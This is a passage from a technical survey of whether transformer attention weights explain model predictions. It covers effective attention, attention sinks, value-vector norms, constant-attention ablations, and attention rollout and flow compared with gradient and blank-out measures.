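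However, Bhardwaj and colleagues built the alternatives from random combinations of null-space directions, with a different combination in every row, and such matrices nearly always have full rank. The experiment shows that random sampling won't find an alternative that the model could produce, but not whether a targeted search would. Explaining a classifier's prediction often requires only the classification token's row, and changing a single row of the scores raises their rank by at most one. They conclude only that the weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, and still consider them prone to non-uniqueness.

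They also propose a design that removes most of the problem. Each head gets value vectors of 512 numbers, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. In a model trained on IMDB, the null space stayed empty for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. With 64-number keys, accuracy on IMDB was 0.877, versus 0.803 for the ordinary design, but the larger value vectors also add parameters. Even when attention weights are unique, they don't measure a token's effect on the output, because a heavily weighted token can have a tiny value vector.

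### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggested keeping only the part of the weights that reaches the output. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the null space of $T$, the effective attention for a row $a$ is

$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (a \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

The subtracted part contributes nothing, so $a^{\perp}T = aT$. Effective attention can contain negative numbers and doesn't have to sum to 1. In the earlier single-layer example, where S had a weight of 0.8 and a value of zero, the effective attention on S is 0, and on C it is still 0.1.

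On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention in BERT were identical for passages no longer than the head dimension of 64 tokens. Beyond that, their correlation fell as the passages grew longer. They differed most visibly at the separator token, [SEP], which BERT's input format places at the end of each segment. Raw attention had a high peak at this token in the middle layers and a sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. Both peaks disappeared from the effective attention, so much of the weight on these tokens lay in the null space and did not affect the heads' output.

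Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this on more data. They trained BERT-base on five language-understanding tasks and used an existing image classifier to sort attention matrices by their visual pattern. Vertical stripes, which appear when many positions attend to the same token, mostly come from attention to the separator and [CLS], BERT's classification token.

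| Task | Vertical stripes, raw attention | Vertical stripes, effective attention |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 27.9% | 11.5% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 31.8% | 13.0% |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 27.9% | 5.1% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 35.5% | 13.6% |

In the last layer, the separator lost its dominance on every task except SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed, although Brunner and colleagues had expected it to fall too, based on a single example.

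These drops are puzzlingly large for MRPC. Brunner and colleagues counted an average of 58 tokens per example in its development set, and at that length the two kinds of attention should usually be identical. Padding, the blank tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length, may explain the size of the drops. If the calculation included padding up to the maximum of 128 tokens, even short examples would have had a large null space.

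Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying transformers because it is "more pertinent to the model output by design". They did not test whether it predicts how the output changes when tokens are removed or replaced, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would.

In short texts, effective attention is usually the same as raw attention. If the rows of $T$ are linearly independent, the null space contains only the zero vector, so a token keeps its full weight however small its value vector is. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) compares effective attention with a score that multiplies each weight by the norm of the vector it applies to. That score differs from raw attention in texts of any length.

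The other reason is that effective attention depends only on $T$ and the head's output, so any two sets of weights with the same output have the same effective attention, which makes it unique. In the scalar example, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both have an effective attention of about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which ranks the third token first. But if the head uses the first set, raising the third value by 1 adds only 0.1 to the output, while raising the middle value by 1 adds 0.8. The subtraction removes information that doesn't affect the current output but determines how the output responds when a value changes.

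### A version that sums to one

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, want scores that are still proper attention weights, because people find negative weights hard to interpret. Their "efficient attention" subtracts only the null-space part whose entries sum to 0, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. They also claim to prove that no weight becomes negative.

The scalar values are enough to refute the claim. With weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) on the values 1, 2 and 3, the method gives about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09). The output stays at 1.15, as it should, but the third weight is negative. The method also turns both sets of weights from the first example into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which hides that the head relied mainly on the middle token.

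Their experiments used Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers instead of transformers. Replacing the learned weights with efficient attention changed the predictions by a root mean square of only 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to rounding and approximation. When the adversarial weights preserved the original predictions well, their efficient attention was also similar to that of the learned weights. For weights applied to the same hidden states, the algebra guarantees this whenever the attention outputs match. The agreement therefore supports the claim that efficient attention is unique, but it does not show that the scores identify the words that caused a prediction.

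### Replacing attention with a constant average

A more drastic test gives a head the same weights for every text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced the weights that each head would have calculated with the head's average attention matrix over a set of unlabelled texts. They did this in the base and large versions of BERT and two related encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They froze the models' parameters and trained only a small classifier on top for each task.

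When every head used a constant attention matrix, scores fell by an average of 8 per cent relative to the original models. Using constant matrices in only the half of the heads that depended least on the text made little difference and sometimes improved the results. The controls for RoBERTa-base show how much of the performance came from the average patterns.

| Weights in every head | Grammaticality | Sentiment | Inference | Named entities | Parts of speech |
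|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the text | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Constant average | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| All zero | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The grammaticality score is a correlation with the correct labels, and the others are accuracy or F1. For sentiment, the classifier reaches 0.80 even when no information moves between tokens, so a small overall drop is weak evidence about attention on that task. Name recognition is more informative. The average pattern recovers nearly all of what attention adds on that task, but less than half on inference.

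About 90 per cent of the average matrices had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40 per cent put most of their weight on the classification or separator tokens. A constant matrix could capture attention to the separator because Hassid and colleagues had moved that token to the same position in every text. Much of a heatmap for such a head therefore shows the head's usual pattern and would look similar for a different text.

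But the tokens still matter in these models. Although the weights are constant, the value vectors come from the current text, so changing a word still changes what the heads pass on. Models that had originally performed better lost more performance with constant weights, and masked-word prediction suffered more than the other tasks. Hassid and colleagues suspect that models are less adaptable on the task they were pretrained for, since ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained on a different task, lost less on masked-word prediction.

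Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B, a decoder with 1,152 attention heads. Its heads have 128 dimensions, so Brunner and colleagues' argument for valid alternative weights applies from the 130th position. They selected the heads whose attention varied least between texts and gave them fixed patterns that depend only on a token's position and its distance from the reading position. Without retraining, average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.37 percentage points with 10 per cent of the heads replaced, 1.79 points with 20 per cent and 4.79 points with 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 84.5 to 73.1 per cent.

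Accuracy depended heavily on which heads were replaced. When Li and colleagues selected them by another measure of variation, replacing 20 per cent lowered average accuracy by 12.1 points. So position alone accounts for the useful part of the attention in some of Qwen3-4B's heads, but the results don't extend to the whole model.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues compared fixing a head's weights with removing the head. When they fixed the weights of half the heads midway through training a smaller language model with 124 million parameters, perplexity was 2.5 per cent higher than with ordinary attention. When they removed the same heads instead, it was 3.0 per cent higher after training on the same amount of text. The heads with fixed weights were still passing on useful information from the tokens they read.

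## Tokens that draw much attention and pass on little

A large attention weight on a short value vector adds little to a head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* therefore measures token $j$'s contribution to position $i$ by the length of $a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.1 and transformed vectors of length 0.5 and 8. They add vectors of length 0.4 and 0.8 to the output, so the second token contributes twice as much as the first, even though its attention weight is an eighth as large.

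### Separator tokens in BERT

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) provided the first clear case. It recorded the attention of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token, [SEP]. Most passages had 128 tokens, including two separators, so the separators would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it had been spread evenly. Heads in earlier layers attended heavily to the classification token, [CLS], and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas.

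Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator, [SEP], is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. They doubted that the separator collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to use, because more than 90 per cent of the separators' attention went to themselves and each other. Heads with a recognisable function also attended to [SEP] when that function did not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and finds the right verb 86.8 per cent of the time, but words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in that head.

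They supported this with gradients. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the derivative of BERT's loss with respect to that attention becomes very small. This derivative is the dot product of the vector $f(x_j)$ with the gradient at the head's output, so it can be small because $f(x_j)$ is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. The derivative also treats the other attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't measure what would happen if the separator were removed and other tokens received its share of the attention.

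A year later, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* analyzed vector lengths on the same Wikipedia data. For [SEP], the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where attention was higher. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. When the weights were multiplied by the vector lengths, the contributions of the special tokens and punctuation were generally small, as expected under the no-op reading.

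BERT also gave rarer words longer vectors, a pattern almost absent from the raw attention weights. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and 0.06 with its attention weight. For most other tokens, correcting for vector length makes a moderate difference, since the lengths within a head typically vary by about 22 per cent around their average.

In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors also matched human word alignments better than the weights alone. Neither result comes from an ablation test. A long vector doesn't necessarily affect the prediction, because other vectors can cancel it out and later layers may not use it.

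### The first token in language models

Decoders concentrate their attention in a similar way, usually on the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* named this phenomenon the "attention sink" in 2023, after finding it throughout Llama-2-7B above the lowest two layers. The paper attributes the sink's position to the causal mask, which makes the first token visible to every later one and therefore easy to turn into a sink during training.

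In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues counted the heads in which the first token receives more than 30 per cent of the attention on average.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

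Most of these heads attend to the first token even when the text is meaningless, so the token's relevance to the text cannot explain the attention. In the last column, every position in the Mistral and LLaMA models has the same internal vector as the first, and the attention spreads across them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention is also concentrated in Llama 405B, a much larger model, where almost 80 per cent of it goes to the marker that opens the text in a typical prompt.

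Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's hidden vector becomes far longer than those of other tokens after the first layers, while its keys and values are far shorter. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B this growth happens in the same layer where the attention sink appears. Before computing keys and values, a layer rescales each hidden vector, which preserves a few huge entries of the first token's vector and shrinks the rest. The resulting key is short, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so the first token still gets high attention scores.

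Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its value vectors carry no information about the rest of the text, regardless of their length. If every text opens with the same marker, each head gets the same value vector from that position, whatever the user wrote.

### Why heads need a sink

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to some token even when it has nothing to contribute. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

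Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head can be nearly silent in this way only if the sink's value is small. Let the sink receive at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, let no value vector be longer than $V$, and let the head's output be no longer than $\delta$. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

since the other tokens can cancel at most $\epsilon V$ of what the sink contributes. With 95 per cent of the attention on the sink, a maximum value length of 5 and an output of at most 0.1, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.37.

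Partly active heads can also use a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes heads that need only part of their attention and send the rest to the first token. The process may also reinforce itself. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), high attention on a token pushes its value vector towards zero, and a smaller value vector in turn encourages more attention.

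*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax model must develop a sink to solve one kind of task, in which the model has to combine information from the context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. ReLU attention, whose weights do not have to sum to 1, can solve the same task without a sink.

Gu and colleagues found the same dependence on normalisation when they trained small language models. With softmax, 18.2 per cent of the heads had a sink at the first token. With a sigmoid instead, the share was 0.4 per cent when the weights could have any sum and 30.2 per cent when they had to sum to 1. All three versions predicted text about equally well. At one billion parameters, replacing softmax with the unnormalised sigmoid cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

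In another version, every head had an additional learned key with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, which drew strong attention in 73.3 per cent of heads, while the loss stayed almost the same (3.72 against 3.73). Because the key's value was zero, the attention it drew added nothing to the head's output, as with token S in the three-token example.

### Irrelevant content, necessary presence

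Deleting a sink can still ruin a model's predictions. In the line-break experiment from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5.40 with its first four tokens, 5,158 without them and 5.60 with line breaks in their place. The damage varies widely between models. In another test, restoring four initial tokens lowered perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 17.9 to 12.1 in Falcon-7B.

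Deleting a sink that had 95 per cent of the attention makes the other weights grow twentyfold, so a head that had added almost nothing now adds a full-sized mixture of the remaining value vectors. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent too much of this mixing. When they replaced one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B (for example, "greatest" with "best"), the change spread much further through the other positions if they had first removed the opening marker. The measured effect of an ordinary word can therefore depend on whether the sink is present.

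Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as tokens, and distinguished what a sink contains from whether it is present. They found two kinds of sink. In DINOv2-G, one kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other kind had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to many positions, which they call broadcasting. Interventions on the two kinds had different effects on the final patch vectors.

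| Intervention | Sink with a tiny value | Broadcasting sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Insert the value of a sink from another image | Little change | Much less change than with an ordinary token's value |
| Insert an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove the attention to it | Large change | Large change |

A sink that draws high attention may therefore still contribute to the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. But the broadcasting sinks worked almost as well with a value from another image, so much of what they passed on was not specific to the image. A heatmap that highlights such a patch correctly shows that the patch affects the output, but it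 can mislead viewers into thinking that the model found something important in that part of the picture.

Changing the architecture can reduce sinks without making attention a reliable attribution. One such change adds a gate after the attention step that can reduce a head's output. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), this strongly reduces attention to the first token and improves performance. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained with such gates, sinks with tiny values fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

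Another approach adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to giving every text an extra token with a zero key and a zero value. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* trained a small model this way, but the model still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 without them and 18.01 with four of them. A zero key always gets a score of zero, whereas the key that Gu and colleagues added could be trained to match the queries. This may be why only their key replaced the first token as the main target of attention.

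### Primes in a number-theory transformer

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found a similar mismatch in a model that doesn't process language. He trained a small two-layer encoder to classify elliptic curves, equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, by rank. Curves of rank 0 have finitely many rational solutions, and curves of rank 1 have infinitely many. The input is a sequence of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. The trace at a prime position $p$ reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo $p$, and the traces at the primes determine all the others. The model classifies about 99 per cent of curves correctly from its classification token.

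Konda measured the effect of each position by activation patching. He ran the model on a rank-1 curve, replaced the vector at one position with the vector from a rank-0 curve, and recorded how much of the difference between the two curves' outputs this restored. The table gives the averages over 200 pairs of curves, next to the attention from one head in the first layer.

| Position | Patching effect | Attention |
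|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 9 | 0.016 | negligible |
| 26 | 0.015 | negligible |
| 25 | 0.015 | negligible |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 11 (outside the top ten) | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 11 receives the most attention, but its effect is not among the ten largest. The largest effect comes from position 31, which receives almost no attention. Position 13 ranks second on both measures. Attention is a better guide to the general pattern than to the effects of individual positions. Konda trained 50 models, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to composite numbers. Even so, three composite positions with negligible attention have effects among the ten largest.

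The attention column covers only one head, although Konda says that 11 and 13 also receive the most attention across the model's layers. He did not measure value vectors, so we don't know whether 11 has little effect because its vector is short. The low effect of 11 is surprising given his analysis of individual neurons. The neuron that best separates the two classes weights the primes almost exactly in the order of $\log p / p$, which is 0.22 for 11 and 0.11 for 31. Even allowing for the wider range of the trace at 31, position 11 should affect this neuron at least as much as position 31 does.

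The timing of the patch might explain the discrepancy. If Konda replaced the vectors after the first layer's attention step, the patch would miss any information that had already passed from position 11 to the classification token. The paper doesn't specify the timing, so the table is weaker evidence against attention than it first appears.

### What vector lengths correct

Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's transformed value vector fixes the error within a head. A sink with a tiny value vector gets almost no credit, even in short texts where effective attention would leave its weight unchanged. The corrected score agrees with a test that sets the value vector to zero, but it doesn't reflect the damage from deleting the sink.

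Rollout also errs by giving attention and the residual connection equal weight. Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, found that the vector entering a layer is typically about 100 times as long as the vector that attention adds to it. Under rollout, the share of a position's credit that stays on the residual connection through 32 layers is $0.5^{32}$, less than one part in a billion. If the two were weighted 100 to 1, the share would be $(100/101)^{32}$, or about 0.73. Equal weighting therefore gives far too much credit to earlier tokens, and the excess grows with each layer.

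Silva and colleagues replaced the equal weights with weights based on the two lengths. Their score, called Influence, starts at 1 for the tokens of interest and 0 for all others. In its simplified form, each layer updates the score of position $k$ as follows:

$$I_k' = \frac{r_k I_k + \sum_i a_{ki} I_i}{r_k + 1}$$

Here $r_k$ is the length of the vector entering the layer divided by the length of the attention update. Setting $r_k = 1$ gives rollout.

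With a ratio of 100 in the three-token example, the score of S for position Q falls from 0.64 to about 0.016, and Q itself gets 0.98. C gets only 0.002, so S still scores eight times as high as C, although S passes on nothing. The formula corrects the balance between a position and the tokens it attends to, but not the ranking of those tokens, because it does not use their value vectors. The unsimplified formula weights each token by the length of the vector entering the layer. This would make the error worse for sinks, because their vectors are unusually long when they enter the layer and become short only when converted to value vectors.

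Silva and colleagues tested how well the score of an instruction, or of a fact hidden in a long text, predicts whether Mistral-7B will produce the right output. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a successful case scores higher than an unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Influence | Rollout | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise in French | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
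| Find a hidden fact | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Produce a given JSON format | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

An AUC of 0.24 means that rollout usually gave the instruction a higher score when the model ignored it. Text length probably explains much of this. As the text gets longer, rollout's score for an instruction at the start of the prompt rises, partly because rollout is biased towards early positions. Models also tend to follow instructions less reliably in long texts. The comparison supports correcting for the residual connection, but it does not test whether Influence identifies the individual tokens that change the output. On the JSON task, raw attention, which has no such correction, did as well as Influence.

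## Rollout and attention flow in their original tests

Rollout and attention flow did much better in the experiments that introduced them. Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a model that predicts whether the next verb in an English sentence should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should base its answer on "key". "Cabinets" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that could mislead the model. The task suits tests of attribution because grammar determines which word should matter.

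### Predicting the number of a verb

The model had six layers, eight attention heads per layer, and 128-dimensional vectors. Abnar and Zuidema built it from the same blocks as GPT-2 but left out the causal mask and added a [CLS] token for the classifier. The model classified 96 per cent of the sentences correctly.

They compared the attention scores with two other measures of importance, the input gradient and blank-out. Blank-out replaces a token with a placeholder and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average Spearman correlations over 2,000 test sentences, using the attention scores of [CLS] at three depths.

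| Score | Blank-out, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer already reaches 0.69, almost the same as rollout and flow after six layers. Against gradients, first-layer raw attention is level with rollout and somewhat behind flow. The large advantage of rollout and flow therefore depends on comparing them with raw attention from the last layer, and above layer three [CLS] attends to all tokens almost equally. Still, someone without blank-out scores would not have known to use the first layer, which favours methods that combine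 all layers.

The low starting value of rollout and flow follows from their formula. In the first layer, both halve all of [CLS]'s attention weights and then add 0.5 to its weight on itself. The order of the other tokens stays the same, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 can only come from [CLS] moving up the ranking. Under rollout, this added weight halves with each layer, reaching 1/64 by the sixth. Part of rollout's improvement with depth therefore probably comes from [CLS] losing this added weight, rather than from better tracing of the words.

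An average of 0.71 also leaves room for serious errors. In the earlier example, a score got this value by ranking twenty tokens correctly except that it put the least influential one first. Results varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow.

### The subject and the attractor

One of the test sentences begins "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP is a tag for a proper noun. The model correctly predicted a singular verb. Changing "article" to "articles" flipped the prediction, so the model used the subject. Rollout and attention flow both gave high scores to "article", but also to the attractor, "systems".

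The high score seems to credit a word that played no part, since "systems" has no bearing on the correct verb form. Abnar and Zuidema do not report a corresponding test that replaces "systems" with "system". If that replacement did not change the probability of a singular verb, the high score would be wrong by that test. If the probability rose, "systems" had made a plural verb more likely, and the score would correctly reflect the size of its influence but not show that it worked against the prediction.

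Another of their examples shows why grammar alone cannot decide this. The model got the verb wrong after "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for a plural noun. Both methods scored "NNS" highly, although the subject of the missing verb is "female". When Abnar and Zuidema replaced "NNS" with the tag for a singular proper noun, the prediction flipped. The high score was justified because the model had relied on a word it should have ignored. The model could have relied on "systems" in the same way.

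"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also looked at which person BERT attends to when it fills in a masked pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", rollout and flow both agreed with the pronoun BERT preferred. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow did. These two examples show agreement with BERT's output, but the paper did not change the words for the people to test whether those words had caused the output.

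### Weaker results on sentiment

Abnar and Zuidema also tried the scores on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. Averaged over only 100 sentences, the last layer's correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. Rollout and flow still did slightly better than raw attention, but all three correlations were low. This model was not given a blank-out test, so the results do not show whether attention or the gradients reflected its behavior less accurately.

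Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (*GlobEnc*, 2022) investigated which of rollout's simplifications cause the weak agreement. They trained BERT-base on sentiment (SST-2), inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain), and compared several versions of rollout with gradient times input. For gradient times input, they scored each token by the length of the elementwise product instead of its sum. All the versions of rollout multiply together one matrix per layer and differ only in what the matrices contain.

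| Contents of each layer's matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and an equal residual share (the original rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights and an estimated residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors and an equal residual share | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors, including the actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
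| The same, with both normalisation steps | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On SST-2, the original rollout tends to rank tokens in the opposite order to the gradients. Using vector lengths and the actual residual connection raises the correlation with the gradients to 0.73. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) had already criticized the equal weighting of attention and the residual connection as unjustified. Multiplying across layers does not explain the original rollout's poor result. With the best matrices, the product of all layers reaches a correlation of 0.77 on SST-2, compared with 0.41 for the last layer alone.

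A partial correction can lower the correlation, though. When Modarressi and colleagues included only the first of a layer's two normalisation steps, the correlation on SST-2 fell from 0.73 to −0.21. They suspect that the effects of a few extreme parameters in the two steps partly cancel each other, so an analysis would need to include both steps or neither. All these figures measure agreement with gradients, not with the effect of an intervention. Some of the agreement may arise because gradient times input and the corrected scores both depend on vector lengths.

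In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) tested attribution methods by masking 10 to 90 per cent of the tokens in a text, starting with those that a method scored highest, and averaging the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the method found more influential tokens. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of their five classification datasets. On Yelp reviews, for example, the drop was 0.260 for rollout and 0.383 for raw attention. Their version of attention flow did better than raw attention on four of the five datasets, but worse than integrated gradients on all five. It calculates one joint flow from all output positions, so its results do not carry over directly to the original attention flow.

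### Why rollout gives credit to idle tokens

Rollout adds up every route through the attention matrices. In a text of 12 tokens, each input token has $12^5$, or about 250,000, routes to [CLS] through six layers. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so each route adds a little credit to its input token, whether or not it carries useful information. In a decoder, the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the last position, as *RIFT* (2026) notes.

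Rollout can assign credit between two positions even when the model has cut the direct link between them. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examines a model that estimates a person's pulse from video and keeps only the strongest attention links in each layer. About 48 per cent of the credit that rollout assigned between different positions went to pairs whose direct link the model had cut. This credit may still be correct, because information can pass between two positions through a third. The paper reports that these indirect routes made the heatmaps harder to interpret, but that rollout remained about as faithful as raw attention.

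Multiplying many attention matrices also makes the rows of the product more alike, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) shows using Markov chain theory. Each row holds the token scores for one position, so with more layers the scores depend more on which tokens attract attention in general and less on what that position has used. In the three-token example, two layers gave S a score of 0.64 for Q. With six identical layers, S gets 0.95 for both C and Q, although it still passes on nothing.

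The rows of a rollout matrix can be almost identical even when the model works well. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) calculated rollout over the 24 layers of DINOv2-L, an image model, and measured how far the rows differ with a coefficient that is 0 when they are all equal. The result was 0.0022. If the model mixed its patches this thoroughly, it could not tell them apart, but its patch vectors are good enough to label individual pixels and estimate depth. The paper concludes that something outside rollout keeps the vectors distinct, such as the value matrices, the feed-forward networks, normalisation or the learned weights on DINOv2's residual connections.

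Rows can be similar even when the scores within each row are uneven, since one token can hold most of the credit at every position. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for six language models and found that it concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and varied little between sentences. The paper judges importance by eye and does not test it by intervention.

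Rollout also ignores what happens to information after a head moves it. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, describe it as a linear approximation that counts all heads equally and leaves out the final classifier. A feed-forward network or the classifier may discard what a head copied from "systems", but the rollout score for "systems" stays the same. Because attention weights are never negative, rollout also cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it.

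The calculation also does not use the class that the score is meant to explain. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, rollout estimates what reaches [CLS] regardless of which class the model predicts. For the verb-number model, the explanations of "singular" and "plural" would be identical for any given sentence.

### Why attention flow evens out the scores

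Attention flow shares these omissions because it uses the same matrices, but long routes lose much less credit than they do in rollout. If a route has six edges, each with a weight of 0.5, rollout multiplies the weights and gets 1/64, while attention flow lets the route carry the full 0.5.

The method also calculates each token's maximum flow separately, so two tokens can each use the full capacity of an edge they both depend on. No token can score above 1, the total capacity of the edges at the output position, but many can come close to it at once. In the three-token example, S scores 2.1 times as high as Q under rollout but only 1.5 times as high under attention flow.

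Abnar and Zuidema noticed that flow gives the most-attended tokens similar scores. They considered this useful because rollout's simplifications do not justify its sharper scores. Similar scores may be good enough for finding a group of tokens that contains the important ones, but they are less suited to finding tokens in that group that play no part in the prediction. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report that their version of attention flow spread the credit "almost uniformly" over the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart" and failed to single out "smart".

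*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a low score was misleading. When RoBERTa classified the sentiment of "John is a good killer", it gave negative a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji lowered this to 0.10 and made positive the most likely class, at 0.59. Among the ordinary tokens, attention flow still ranked "killer" highest and gave the emoji a low score. "Killer" may well have influenced the output, but the ranking did not reflect the emoji's effect on the classification. Some heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, so averaging over the heads had hidden a signal present in the weights.

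They also found evidence for attention flow. They trained a transformer to find truth values that make a logical formula true. In "b or (a and not a)", the part in brackets is always false, so only b matters. The two occurrences of a received much less flow than b, even when the order was reversed. The scores therefore matched the logic of these two formulas, but this doesn't show that the tokens for a had no effect on the model's output.

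### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical reason to trust attention flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. A payoff function $v$ states what each group of players, or coalition, would earn. A player's share is the amount that the payoff grows when the player joins, averaged over all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ players could arrive:

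$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

Here $P_i^R$ is the set of players who arrive before player $i$ in the order $R$. Shapley values divide the whole payoff and give equal shares to players who contribute equally to every coalition. They also give nothing to a null player, one who never changes the payoff. Attention scores lack this last property. If the payoff were the model's prediction, a token whose removal never changed the prediction, whatever other tokens were missing, would always have a Shapley value of zero.

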